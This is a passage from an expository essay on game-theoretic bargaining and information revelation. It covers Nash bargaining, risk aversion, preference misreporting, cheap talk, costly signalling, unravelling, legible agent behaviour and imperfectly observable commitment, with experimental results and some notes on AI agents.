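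*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) calls this normative disagreement. It arises when agents follow different welfare functions, which are rules for ranking outcomes by how good they are for everyone involved. Some proposals are easy to dismiss, because no impartial welfare function ranks an outcome that gives the two agents 1 and 11 above one that gives them 15 and 10. When the agents' positions are symmetric, a fair coin settles the matter under any impartial rule. Reasonable rules can conflict only when the positions differ, as they do with plans A and B.

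Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them, in most cases giving them full knowledge of each other's rewards. Agents trained to cooperate in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma also cooperated with partners they had not trained with. In asymmetric bargaining games, agents did somewhat worse with unfamiliar partners that followed the same welfare function and much worse with those that followed a different one. In a coin-collecting game, some agents misread a partner's attempt to even out the rewards as defection and punished it.

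Agents did better when they could switch between several welfare functions after noticing that a partner was following a different one. Coordination then failed only if they had no acceptable welfare function in common. But if the first agent will accept either plan and the second will accept only the equal one, plan B, they will choose plan B and the first will get 2 instead of 4. Each agent therefore has a reason to appear inflexible about fairness, just as a buyer has a reason to hide how much he would pay.

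## What exposed preferences cost their owner

A buyer who shows how much she would pay removes the risk of a missed sale, but she may pay more as a result. Suppose a seller names a final price for an object that is worth nothing to him. The buyer's valuation, v, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the seller can't see v, a price of x sells the object with probability 1 − x and earns him x(1 − x) on average, which is highest at x = 1/2. The buyer gains v − 1/2 if v is above 1/2 and nothing otherwise, so her expected gain is

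∫ (v − 1/2) dv, from 1/2 to 1, = 1/8.

If the seller sees v exactly, he charges v. Every buyer then gets the object, and none of them gains anything from it.

| Expected gain | Valuation hidden | Valuation visible |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | 1/8 | 0 |
| Seller | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Total | 3/8 | 1/2 |

Visibility raises the total surplus by 1/8, because buyers with valuations below 1/2 can now trade. The buyer loses 1/8 only because the seller can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If they instead split the surplus evenly, she would get 1/4 on average, twice what she gets by hiding her valuation. She benefits on average from showing it if she keeps more than a quarter of the surplus.

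Buyers with high valuations need a larger share than that. A buyer with a valuation of 0.9 gains 0.4 when her valuation is hidden, so she would have to keep at least 44% of the surplus to do as well when it is visible. A buyer with a valuation below 1/2 has nothing to lose, since the usual price is already more than she would pay. Buyers may therefore do better by revealing only part of what they know, and a software agent that reveals its client's exact limit can leave the client with none of the surplus.

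### Visible risk aversion

An agent can lose from exposure even when neither side can dictate the price. The best-known theory of how two such parties divide a surplus is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950. It uses utility functions that describe how an agent feels about risk. For example, an agent whose utility is the square root of her money gets a utility of 10 from 100 and 5 from 25. A coin toss for 100 or nothing gives her an average utility of 5, so she values it the same as 25 for certain. A risk-neutral agent, who cares only about the average amount, would want 50 to give up the coin toss.

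Nash looked for a rule that picks one agreement from all those available. As Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, set out, he required the rule to have four properties:

- No other available agreement would make one party better off without hurting the other.
- Parties in identical positions get identical utilities.
- Removing agreements that the rule wouldn't have chosen doesn't change its choice.
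- The choice doesn't depend on the arbitrary zero point and unit of each party's utility scale.

Nash proved that the only rule with all four properties is the criterion mentioned earlier, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains in utility over what they would get without a deal.

Suppose a risk-neutral party and the square-root agent divide 100 and get nothing if they disagree. If the square-root agent receives x, the product of their utilities is (100 − x)√x. This is highest when 100 − x = 2x, so she gets 33.3 and the risk-neutral party gets 66.7. Two risk-neutral parties would get 50 each.

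She gets less because she is more afraid that the talks will collapse. Suppose the risk-neutral party demands 60 and she holds out for an even split. He would rather settle for 50 than insist on 60 if insisting carries more than a 16.7% chance of ending the talks. She would rather settle for 40 than insist on 50 if the chance is above 10.6%, so she gives way first. By the same comparison, she keeps giving way first until his share reaches 66.7, after which he does. In *Back to Bargaining Basics*, Rasmusen (2020) similarly found that the more risk-averse player gets the smaller share, using a model in which each player chooses how tough to be and toughness always carries some risk of breakdown.

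Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved a general version in 1981. Under Nash's solution and other well-known ones, a bargainer does better against a more risk-averse opponent, if both opponents being compared rank riskless outcomes the same way. Roth (1986) writes in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* that Ariel Rubinstein's model, in which players take turns making offers and lose value with each delay, makes the same prediction.

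Risk aversion can help a bargainer, however, if an agreement might leave her worse off than no agreement, as Roth and Rothblum (1982) showed in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*. Suppose the same two parties divide 100 lottery tickets, and each ticket gives its holder a 1% chance of winning 16 instead of 4. If each would get 1 without an agreement, Nash's solution gives the square-root agent only 37.5 tickets. If each would get 9 without an agreement, it gives her about 54. In the second case she risks ending up with 4 when she could have had 9, so the other party has to offer her better odds to accept that risk.

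The general result also has exceptions in other models. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* finds that risk aversion can raise a bargainer's payoff in some versions of Rubinstein's game, even with full information. Osborne studied a war of attrition with hidden information and found that a player may want others to think he is more risk-averse than he really is.

### Lying about preferences

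The square-root agent gets only 33.3 if the other side knows her utility function, so she has a reason to misreport it. Suppose a mediator asks both parties for their utility functions and applies Nash's solution to the answers. The first party reports that her utility is money to the power a, and the second reports money to the power b. Neither may claim to enjoy risk, so neither exponent can be above 1. The first party receives a/(a + b) of the money. A higher a gets her more whatever b is, so she should report a = 1, which amounts to claiming she is risk-neutral. The second party should do the same, so they split the money evenly.

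Crawford and Varian reached this result for the division of a single good in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (1979). In the example, the square-root agent gains 16.7 by lying, and the risk-neutral party, who had no reason to lie, loses the same amount. No money is wasted, but the mediator learns nothing about either party's attitude to risk.

Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, considered parties who divide several goods and can both misreport their utilities. He proved that this game has equilibria with the same results as a market in which the parties have equal budgets and act on their true preferences. Suppose two parties divide 10 loaves of bread and 10 bottles of wine. In the market, one would spend three quarters of her budget on bread and the other quarter on wine, and the other party would do the reverse. She would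 get 7.5 loaves and 2.5 bottles, and he would get the rest. They can reach this division even though both lie, so misreporting need not destroy the gains from having different priorities. But Sobel's theorem doesn't rule out worse equilibria.

As in the game of sealed offers, lying can also prevent a deal. Suppose two agents can carry out a joint plan that costs 10 in total, and its success is worth 8 to each. If a mediator divides the cost so that their declared gains are equal, two honest agents pay 5 each and gain 3. An agent that declares a worth of 4 pays 3 and gains 5, while its honest partner pays 7 and gains 1. If both declare 4, their declared total of 8 doesn't cover the cost, so they make no deal and gain nothing.

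Zlotkin and Rosenschein's *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (1996) analyses what software agents built by different designers should declare when their goals are private, and when others know the goals but not how much they are worth. Two cars at an intersection, for instance, can tell from each other's lanes where the other is going, but not how urgent the trip is. The paper compares a strict way of handling declared worths with a tolerant one. The strict one was more stable, meaning that designers had less to gain from building manipulative agents, but less efficient, meaning that agents wasted more of what they could gain from agreements.

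One of their examples also shows why an agent might conceal a goal completely. A husband wants to do carpentry in the garage, and his wife is about to take the car out of it to drive to a baseball game. The garage will be empty whether or not he mentions his plans, but if he does, she could ask for something in return for moving the car.

### When exposure affects later dealings

The buyer in the first example could not change her valuation. If she can raise it by investing, exposure may reduce the total gain as well as her share. Suppose she can spend 0.1 on equipment that doubles what the object is worth to her, so that her valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The seller knows about the equipment. If he can't see her valuation, he charges 1. She then gains 0.25 on average, or 0.15 after paying for the equipment, which is more than the 0.125 she would get without it.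 If he can see her valuation, he charges exactly that much, so she doesn't invest.

The seller earns 0.5 on average whether or not he can see the buyer's valuation, but seeing it reduces the total from 0.65 to 0.5. Economists call this hold-up, where one party makes an investment it can't recover elsewhere and the other uses the resulting need to demand better terms. The buyer would still invest if the two agreed on a binding price of 1 beforehand.

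An agent that reveals its preferences in one bargain can also get a worse deal in the next. Suppose a monthly subscription is worth either 10 or 6 to a customer, with equal probability, and the seller sets a new price in each of two months. If he asks 9 in the first month, a customer who values it at 10 gains 1 by accepting. But only a customer with that valuation would accept, so he then charges her 10 in the second month and she gains nothing more. If she refuses, he can't distinguish her from a customer who values it at 6, so he does best to charge 6 in the second month, and she gains 4. She is therefore better off refusing any first price between 6 and 10, even though she would accept it if there were no second month.

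The term "ratchet effect" comes from studies of Soviet planning. Planners raised the targets of factories that exceeded them, so managers had a reason to hold back output they could easily have produced, and the economy lost that output. Managers would have had less reason to hide their capacity if planners could have credibly promised not to raise the targets.

### Experiments with hidden and visible prizes

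In Nash's theory, what people know about each other matters only if it concerns their utilities. Testing this is difficult because an experimenter can't see how people feel about risk. Roth and Michael Malouf got around this in an experiment published in 1979 by having players divide lottery tickets instead of money. A player with 40% of the tickets had a 40% chance of winning a personal prize, and players who failed to agree won nothing.

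Each player could only win a prize or get nothing. A player's utility from an agreement can therefore be measured by the chance of winning, whatever the prize or the player's attitude to risk. The players knew how the tickets would be divided, so they also knew each other's utilities. Nash's solution predicts an even split of the tickets whether or not the players know each other's prizes.

Roth and Malouf had each participant play four games against different anonymous opponents, communicating by computer. In one condition, both players in each of 11 pairs knew both prizes. In the other, each player in eight pairs knew only their own prize and could not reveal it. The table shows player 1's average share of the tickets minus player 2's, in percentage points.

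| Prize for player 1 | Prize for player 2 | Most tickets player 2 could get | Lead when both prizes were known | Lead when each knew only their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1 | $1 | 60% | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 | $3.75 | 100% | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 | $3.75 | 60% | 21.6 | 2.5 |

When the prizes differed, a 50-point lead in tickets for the player with the smaller prize would have given both players the same expected winnings. Players who could see both prizes moved a good part of the way towards that division, which left the player with the larger prize with fewer tickets. Players who couldn't see both split the tickets almost evenly.

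The sample was small, but Roth and Malouf found the same pattern in a later experiment in which players divided chips. Some players could exchange a chip for one cent and others for three. When both knew this, the players with the less valuable chips received about 42 more chips than their partners. In every other condition players divided the chips almost evenly, and only 7 of 184 games ended without agreement. In some games, giving player 2 one more chip meant giving player 1 two fewer. Nash's solution predicts a lead of 37.5 chips for player 1 in these games, assuming that utility rises in proportion to money, but players who didn't know what each other's chips were worth still chose nearly equal numbers. People seemed to equalise whatever they could both see.

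Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, tested whose knowledge of the prizes mattered. One player in each pair had a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize. Either both players knew both prizes, only the $20 player did, only the $5 player did, or neither did. In half of the pairs, the instructions also made it common knowledge who knew what, meaning that both players knew it, both knew that the other knew it, and so on. In the other half, players were unsure whether their opponent knew their prize. This made eight conditions.

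How players divided the tickets depended on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. If not, agreements clustered around an equal split, even when the $20 player knew both. If the $5 player did know, many pairs still split the tickets equally, but others agreed on around 20% for the $20 player and 80% for the $5 player, which gives each expected winnings of $4.

A visible prize can cost the $20 player money. With an even split of the tickets, the players' expected winnings are $10 and $2.50. If they agree halfway between an even split and equal expected winnings, the $20 player gets 35% of the tickets, and the expected winnings become $7 and $3.25. The $20 player loses four times as much as the $5 player gains. The $20 players seem to have understood the danger. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, notes that when only they knew both prizes, and both players knew this, they usually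 refused to reveal their own prize. Many $5 players suspected unfair treatment, but most still settled for an even split.

The lecture slides *Nash Bargaining* give the share of games that ended without agreement.

| Who knew both prizes | Common knowledge who knew what | Not common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
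| Both players | 17% | 26% |

Disagreement was most common when only the $5 player knew both prizes but didn't know that the other player lacked this information. Roth explains that the $20 player might honestly doubt that the other prize was only $5, and the $5 player couldn't tell whether the doubt was a bargaining ploy. Without common knowledge, $5 players who knew both prizes got better terms when they reached agreement than those who knew only their own prize, but they reached agreement less often, so on average they earned no more.

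### Why utilities alone can't explain the results

The players' utilities were the same functions of the tickets in every condition, but the agreements changed. A theory that uses only utilities cannot explain this. Better information about a prize might have changed the agreements by giving players more to say while they negotiated. Roth, Malouf and Keith Murnighan tested this explanation in 1981 by stating the prizes in chips. Some players knew how many chips their opponent could win but not how much the chips were worth. They could make the same arguments about chips that players in the earlier experiment had made about dollars, but they split the tickets almost evenly, as if they knew nothing about their opponent's prize.

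Another possibility is that players cared about each other's winnings. *Nash Bargaining* points out that the test assumes they care only about their own. If a $5 player dislikes earning less than the other player, the number of tickets no longer measures the $5 player's utility, and learning the other prize can change what the $5 player wants. Crawford replies that most $20 players hid their prizes, which players who simply wanted to be fair would not do.

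Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, proposed that information about prizes changes what players expect each other to accept. To test whether expectations matter on their own, they had players with prizes of $40 or $10 play 15 games against a computer, which the players believed was another person. The computer got some players used to an even split and others used to a division that gave the $10 player about 80% of the tickets. Players then bargained with others from their own group and could see each opponent's recent results. Groups with different expectations reached different agreements, even though all the players knew both prizes.

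Crawford explains most of these results by treating bargaining as a coordination problem. Many divisions are equilibria, because a player who expects the other to insist on a particular division does best to accept it. Shared ideas of fairness help players settle on the same one. They try to equalise money if both know the prizes, and lottery tickets otherwise. On this view, a player with a large prize hides it so that the other cannot appeal to equal winnings, and a player with a small prize accepts an even split of the tickets to avoid ending up with nothing. Roth developed a similar theory, but it did not fully explain how often players disagreed in a larger experiment in 1988.

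Attitudes to risk seem to affect bargaining as the theory predicts. Murnighan, Roth and Françoise Schoumaker measured these attitudes by asking people to choose between gambles and certain amounts, then paired more risk-averse people with less risk-averse ones. In some games, an agreement could leave players worse off than disagreement. As predicted, the more risk-averse players did better in these games than in the others. But these effects were smaller than some of the effects of knowing the other player's prize. Roth noted that the prizes were modest, and that risk aversion might matter more when people have more to lose.

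## How an agent can prove what it wants

A buyer with a low spending limit would pay less if the seller could see that limit, and an honest partner would find cooperation easier if others could see its honesty. But dishonest partners and buyers with high limits would like to make the same claims. An agent can back up a claim by talking, giving something up as a signal, showing evidence or acting in a revealing way. How much others learn depends on how hard it would be for a liar to do the same.

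### Talk

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it is free and nobody can check it or hold the sender to it. Suppose a department needs some amount of money between 0 and 1 million, with every amount equally likely. Head office doesn't know the amount and wants to grant exactly what the department needs. The department wants 0.1 million more than it needs. Each side's loss is the squared difference between the actual grant and the grant that side wants.

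The department can't credibly state its exact need, because if head office believed it, a department that needed 0.5 would ask for 0.6. But it can credibly say whether its need is below or above 0.3. Head office then grants the average need in that range, which is 0.15 or 0.65. A department that needs exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two grants, so it has no preference between them. Departments that need less prefer 0.15 and those that need more prefer 0.65, so none has a reason to lie.

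If the department wants b more than it needs, the cut-off t has to satisfy

t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = ½(1 − 4b).

The cut-off falls as the bias b rises, and reaches 0 when b is 1/4. At that bias or higher, every department would claim a high need, so head office learns nothing from the claim.

Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved in *Strategic Information Transmission* that a sender with a bias can at most reveal which of several ranges the truth lies in. In this example, where b is the size of the bias, the maximum number of ranges is the largest N for which 2bN(N − 1) is below 1. Each range is 4b longer than the one below it, so messages are vaguest about high needs.

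| Bias b | Most ranges the department can distinguish |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.04 | 4 |
| 0.08 | 3 |
| 0.12 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (the message says nothing) |

The vagueness hurts the department as well. With a bias of 0.1, its average loss is 0.041 and head office's is 0.031. If head office could see the need, those losses would fall to 0.01 and 0, so the department would gain on average from being readable, even though it would never get the extra 0.1. Talk can also convey nothing, because there is always an equilibrium in which the department's message is unrelated to the need and head office ignores it.

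An unreliable channel can help. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) takes the same example and adds a 1 in 126 chance that a random message replaces the department's. The department can then tell head office which of three ranges its need falls in, with cut-offs at 0.04 and 0.32, and head office's average loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300. When head office gets the message for the lowest range, it has to allow for an error, so it grants 0.1 instead of 0.02. That is closer to what a department with a low need wants, so the department is more willing to admit that its need is low. With enough noise, talk can be informative even if the bias is between 1/4 and 1/2.

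*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* shows that talk can also reveal more if lying itself lowers the sender's payoff. Some language models behave as if it lowered theirs. In *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026), eight models played the sender, and all of them revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much as the most informative equilibrium allows. They usually stated the true number plus their bias. A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating. Telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. When the prompt included the number of ranges in the equilibrium, the models trained to reason step by step named a correct range in 20–99% of their messages, so they could be strategically vague but rarely were unprompted.

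People also tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. Receivers often trust biased messages too much, which *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) calls credulity. Neither habit follows from the incentives, so a receiver can't count on an agent with different training to be as open.

### Signals that liars can't afford

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described how an action can be convincing if it is harder for some types of people than for others. Suppose an employer pays 10 to people it thinks enjoy the work, because they will stay, and 4 to people it thinks don't. Applicants can first take an unpaid course, each month of which is as bad as losing 1 for those who enjoy the work and 3 for those who don't.

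Being believed is worth 6 to either type. A course of e months separates them if those who enjoy the work are willing to take it and the others aren't, which requires e ≤ 6 ≤ 3e. Any course of two to six months will do, even if it teaches nothing. In general, if being believed is worth G, a signal separates the types when

cost to the genuine type ≤ G ≤ cost to the impostor.

The buyer who waited four weeks to prove a low limit used a signal of this kind, since a buyer with more to gain from the deal loses more by waiting. The emotional signs of honesty in Frank's theory would work the same way if they were hard enough for dishonest people to fake.

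People who enjoy the work end up with 8 after taking a two-month course to prove it, although they would get 10 if the employer could see their tastes. They might even be better off if nobody could signal. If 80% of applicants enjoy the work and the employer has to pay everyone the average, each gets 8.8. But once the employer expects people who enjoy the work to take the course, anyone who skips it gets 4.

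### Sinking costs and tying hands

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a state's leaders can show that they would fight for something. They can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or tie their hands by creating a penalty that they will suffer only if they back down. The penalty usually comes from voters or other domestic audiences who dislike broken promises.

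Suppose a country owns an island that it values at either 10 or 2. A rival may demand the island but doesn't know which value is correct. Giving up the island would leave the country with 0. A war would on average leave it with 2 if it values the island at 10, and with −2 if it values the island at 2, so it would fight only if the value is 10. The country can spend slightly more than 2 on a military exercise. If it valued the island at only 2, it would never spend that much to keep it, so the rival can conclude that the value is 10. But the country loses that money even if the rival never planned to demand anything.

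The country's leader could instead vow in public to fight, so that backing down would bring a penalty of 3. A leader who values the island at 2 would now also fight, because −2 is better than −3. If the rival wants to avoid a war, the leader keeps the island and loses nothing by making the vow. If the rival is willing to fight, the two countries will go to war over an island that its owner would otherwise have given up.

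Fearon's two main results are that leaders in his model never bluff with either kind of signal, and that they do better on average by tying their hands, despite the greater risk of war. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating commitment from signalling, which earlier work had often confused. The military exercise reveals a preference the country already has. The vow, like the bet made by Schelling's house buyer, changes what the leader will do, and it can work even if the underlying preference is weak. Real measures often do both. Troops at the border, for example, have already cost money and also make it easier to fight.

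The difference matters to any state that promises to defend others. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) describes how the United States had to make threats of war credible after 1945 on behalf of interests all over the world. *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014) found that formal alliances with nuclear powers seem to deter attacks, but that stationing nuclear weapons on the ally's territory adds no protection beyond that. An alliance ties the protector's hands, while stationing weapons mainly sinks costs, so the finding favours tying hands. It is only a correlation, though, and nuclear powers may choose to station weapons where they expect trouble.

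Other signals don't fit either category neatly. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2021) adds installment costs, which a state keeps incurring over time, and reducible costs, which it can later reduce. Fearon also admitted that real leaders sometimes bluff, which his model can't explain.

### Evidence, and what silence gives away

An agent with solid evidence of what it wants doesn't need to make a sacrifice to be believed. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom analyzed situations in which agents can withhold information but can't lie. Both found that being allowed to stay silent may protect almost no one.

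Suppose an object is worth 60, 70, 80, 90 or 100 to a buyer, with equal probability, and nothing to the seller. They trade at half of what the seller thinks the object is worth to the buyer. The buyer always has proof of her valuation, such as a signed contract to resell the object, and can choose whether to show it.

If no buyer showed proof, the price would be 40. Buyers with valuations of 60 and 70 would pay only 30 and 35 if they proved their valuations, so they do. The seller can then infer that a silent buyer has a valuation of at least 80, and raises the price for silent buyers to 45. This gives the buyer with the next-lowest valuation a reason to show her proof.

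| Valuations of buyers who are still silent | Price for silent buyers | Who would now pay less by showing proof |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 40 | 60 and 70 |
| 80, 90, 100 | 45 | 80 |
| 90, 100 | 47.5 | 90 |
| 100 | 50 | Nobody |

Economists call this unravelling. The buyer with a valuation of 100 never shows anything, but the seller works out her valuation anyway and charges her 50. She would have paid 40 if nobody had been able to prove anything.

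Unravelling stops early if proof is expensive enough. If proof costs 3, the buyer with a valuation of 90 would pay 48 in total if she proved it and 47.5 if she stayed silent, so she and the buyer with a valuation of 100 both stay silent. Unravelling also stops early if some buyers have no proof and the seller can't tell who they are. If half of the buyers at each valuation have none, the price for silent buyers settles at about 42. Buyers who could prove a valuation of 90 or 100 then stay silent and pay that price. But a buyer with a valuation of 60 and no proof also pays 42, instead of the 30 she would pay if she could prove it.

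The seller also has to draw the right conclusion from silence. A naive seller who kept charging silent buyers 40 would let buyers with high valuations conceal them. And all buyers have to want the seller to believe the same thing. If some wanted to seem keen, for instance to get priority when the object is scarce, a silent buyer could be at either end of the range of valuations. Agents may also be able to make their disclosure conditional on the other side's.

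In this example, the average price is 40 with or without unravelling. Buyers with low valuations gain what those with high valuations lose. In other situations, being able to prove the truth can make the informed side worse off on average.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak. The attacker doesn't know the defender's strength and chooses between a major attack, a minor attack and no attack. The table gives the defender's payoff first and the attacker's second.

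| Defender | Major attack | Minor attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0, −2 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Weak | −10, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without further information, the attacker expects a payoff of 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking. It therefore launches a minor attack, and the defender gets 2 whether it is strong or weak.

Now suppose an AI system sees whether the defender is strong, can prove it publicly, and always does what is best for the defender. If the defender is strong, the AI reveals it, because the attacker then stays away and the defender gets 3. The attacker knows this, so it takes silence as a sign of weakness and responds with a major attack. A weak defender gets −10, and the average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The average would still fall if a major attack were much milder, as long as it left a weak defender with less than 1.

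The AI could prevent the loss by committing in advance to silence in both cases. Without a commitment, it would break its silence once it saw that the defender was strong. Mattsson and colleagues point out that the example shows the value of commitment. The loss also depends on the attacker knowing about the AI, because otherwise the attacker would find nothing suspicious in silence. In another of their examples, the AI informs only the defender, who still ends up worse off because the attacker expects the AI to do so, as in Osborne's game.

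### Acting so that others can read the goal

Agents also reveal their goals by pursuing them. The roboticist Anca Dragan and her colleagues called a robot's movement legible if someone who sees part of it can tell where the robot is going. They assumed that observers use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal).

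The observer expects robots to be roughly efficient. In the simplest version, the probability of the robot's path so far, given a goal, is exp(−d), where d is how much longer the whole trip to that goal will be than the shortest route. The whole trip is the path so far plus the shortest way to the goal from where the robot is now.

Suppose a robot in a maze is 10 steps away from both A and B, and the shortest routes to them begin with the same four steps. A robot that goes to A by this route leaves the observer at 50% for the first four steps. Another route to A takes 12 steps but turns away from B at once. After four steps on it, the robot is 8 steps from A and 12 from B. The detour is 2 steps if the robot is going to A and 6 if it is going to B, so the observer's probability for A is

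e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁶) ≈ 98%.

The robot has walked two extra steps to make its goal almost certain to the observer.

Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022), in *Guess what I'm doing*, extended this idea from movements to decisions in general. Their method scores each action by how much better it suits the agent's actual goal n than the other goals it might have:

score = exp(βQₙ) / Σₘ exp(βQₘ).

Here Qₘ is the long-run value of the action to an agent with goal m, and β sets how much differences in value matter. The agent then chooses the actions that bring the highest total score. To test the method, Faria and colleagues showed 150 people videos of a robot heading for one of six coloured areas. People guessed correctly 85% of the time when the robot acted legibly and 70% of the time when it acted efficiently. They took an average of 15.67 seconds with the legible robot and 18.22 seconds with the efficient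 one, counting each wrong guess as the full length of the video.

A detour can also save a team time. *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes a leader and a follower who have to meet at one of several exits, but only the leader knows which one. If the leader takes the shortest route, the follower can't tell two of the exits apart for the first five steps and falls behind, and the pair needs 18 moves. If the leader takes a longer route that makes the exit clear, the follower can take a shortcut, and the pair needs 16. Liu and colleagues train agents to do this by adding a reward bonus for each action that brings the other agents' estimated beliefs closer to the truth.

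In *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025), two simulated agents had to work together to collect six items of food in an order only the leader knew. On the three largest grids, the follower worked out the next item about 8 to 17 steps sooner when the leader acted legibly. Teams with a legible leader finished significantly sooner on five of the seven grid sizes, and about equally fast on the other two.

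In the same paper, Faria and colleagues tested two hunters chasing seven prey. On the smallest grid, a team with a legible leader caught them all in about 90 steps, compared with 113 for a team with an efficient leader. The teams did not differ significantly on the two larger grids. Faria and colleagues suggest that the legible leader's detours gave the prey time to cluster, and warn that legible behaviour may help opponents organise.

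Even this experiment provides little evidence about rivals who can read an agent's goal, because the prey never tried to work out which of them was the next target. They just kept as far as possible from both hunters. Any harm they did to the legible team therefore came from the team's detours, not from what the detours revealed. Cleverer prey could have fled only when they saw that they were next, and saved their energy the rest of the time.

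Agents in these teams also had no reason to mislead each other, whereas a rival might. In the maze, a robot bound for B could take the first four steps of the roundabout route to A and then turn back. It would walk 16 steps instead of 10, and an observer who relied on the formula would be almost certain that it was going to A. A robot that is really going to A walks two extra steps and the impostor walks six, so the detour meets Spence's condition for a signal only if being believed is worth between two and six steps. If it is worth more than six, an impostor will make the detour too, and a careful observer should stop treating it as evidence.

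## Unseen commitments and the advantages of being hard to read

An agent that commits to a course of action gains only if others respond to the commitment, and they may see it unclearly or not at all. In the game below, a leader chooses S or C, and then a follower chooses S or C. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first.

| Leader's choice | Follower chooses S | Follower chooses C |
|---|---|---|
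| S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The follower earns the most by matching the leader's choice. If she sees his choice, he chooses S and earns 5, because C would earn him only 4. If she can't see it, C earns him 1 more than S whatever she does, so both choose C and he earns 4.

### What a little noise does

Suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's choice that is right 99% of the time. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even this slight noise eliminates the leader's advantage. If the follower is certain that the leader will choose S, she will treat a report of C as a mistake and choose S anyway. But the leader could then switch to C and earn 6, so the follower can't be certain of S. In the only equilibrium without randomising, both choose C and the leader earns 4, the same as if the follower had seen nothing.

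Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that the leader keeps nearly all of the advantage if players can randomise. With 1% noise, there is an equilibrium in which the leader chooses S 99% of the time. A report of C is then equally likely to be true or mistaken, so the follower is indifferent between her two actions when she sees one. After that report she chooses S about 49% of the time, which leaves the leader indifferent between S and C, and he earns 4.99.

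In a third equilibrium, the leader almost always chooses C. If reports are wrong with probability e, the leader earns 5 − e/(1 − 2e) in the equilibrium close to full commitment and 4 + e/(1 − 2e) in the one close to none. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed the equilibria of this game at different levels of noise and found that the one close to full commitment exists as long as reports are right at least three quarters of the time.

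| Reports that are wrong | Leader earns without randomising | Leader earns if he mostly chooses C | Leader earns if he mostly chooses S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 4.01 | 4.99 |
| 10% | 4 | 4.13 | 4.88 |
| 20% | 4 | 4.33 | 4.67 |

Van Damme and Hurkens also proposed a theory of how players select an equilibrium, in which they choose the one with high commitment. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, call this selection unusual because players are indifferent in the selected equilibrium, whereas in the rejected one each player strictly prefers their own choice.

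Bagwell's argument relies on the follower having nothing to learn from the report. But if a leader who intends S does C by accident 2% of the time, and reports are still wrong 1% of the time, a report of C is right about two times in three, so the follower acts on it. The leader then does best to intend S and earns about 4.96 without deliberate randomising.

Looking may also take effort. If a look lowers the follower's payoff by 0.01, this game still has an equilibrium in which the leader chooses S 99% of the time and earns 5. The follower looks half the time and otherwise chooses S without looking. But *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, including those in which firms choose quantities, even a small loss of payoff from looking reduces equilibrium payoffs to what they would be if the leader's action were invisible. In the two-firm market from earlier, the firm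 that moves first would earn 16 again instead of 18. By contrast, *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds a randomised equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment in contests where the follower gives up some payoff for a more or less precise signal.

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction with a similar game. Students played it for money, with a new partner each round. In the noisy versions, they drew a numbered chip from an urn to decide whether the follower would get a true or false report.

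| Reports that were wrong | Leaders choosing S in the first round | Leaders choosing S in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10%, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Noise discouraged leaders at first, but most of them learned to commit anyway. They could do so because followers treated the report as if it were the action. In the noisy games, followers who got a report of S responded with C in only 16 of 212 cases. Huck and Müller suspect that leaders in the version without noise sometimes chose C out of boredom. They also think that if leaders had more than two options, play might settle somewhere between full commitment and none.

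### Contracts the other side can't see

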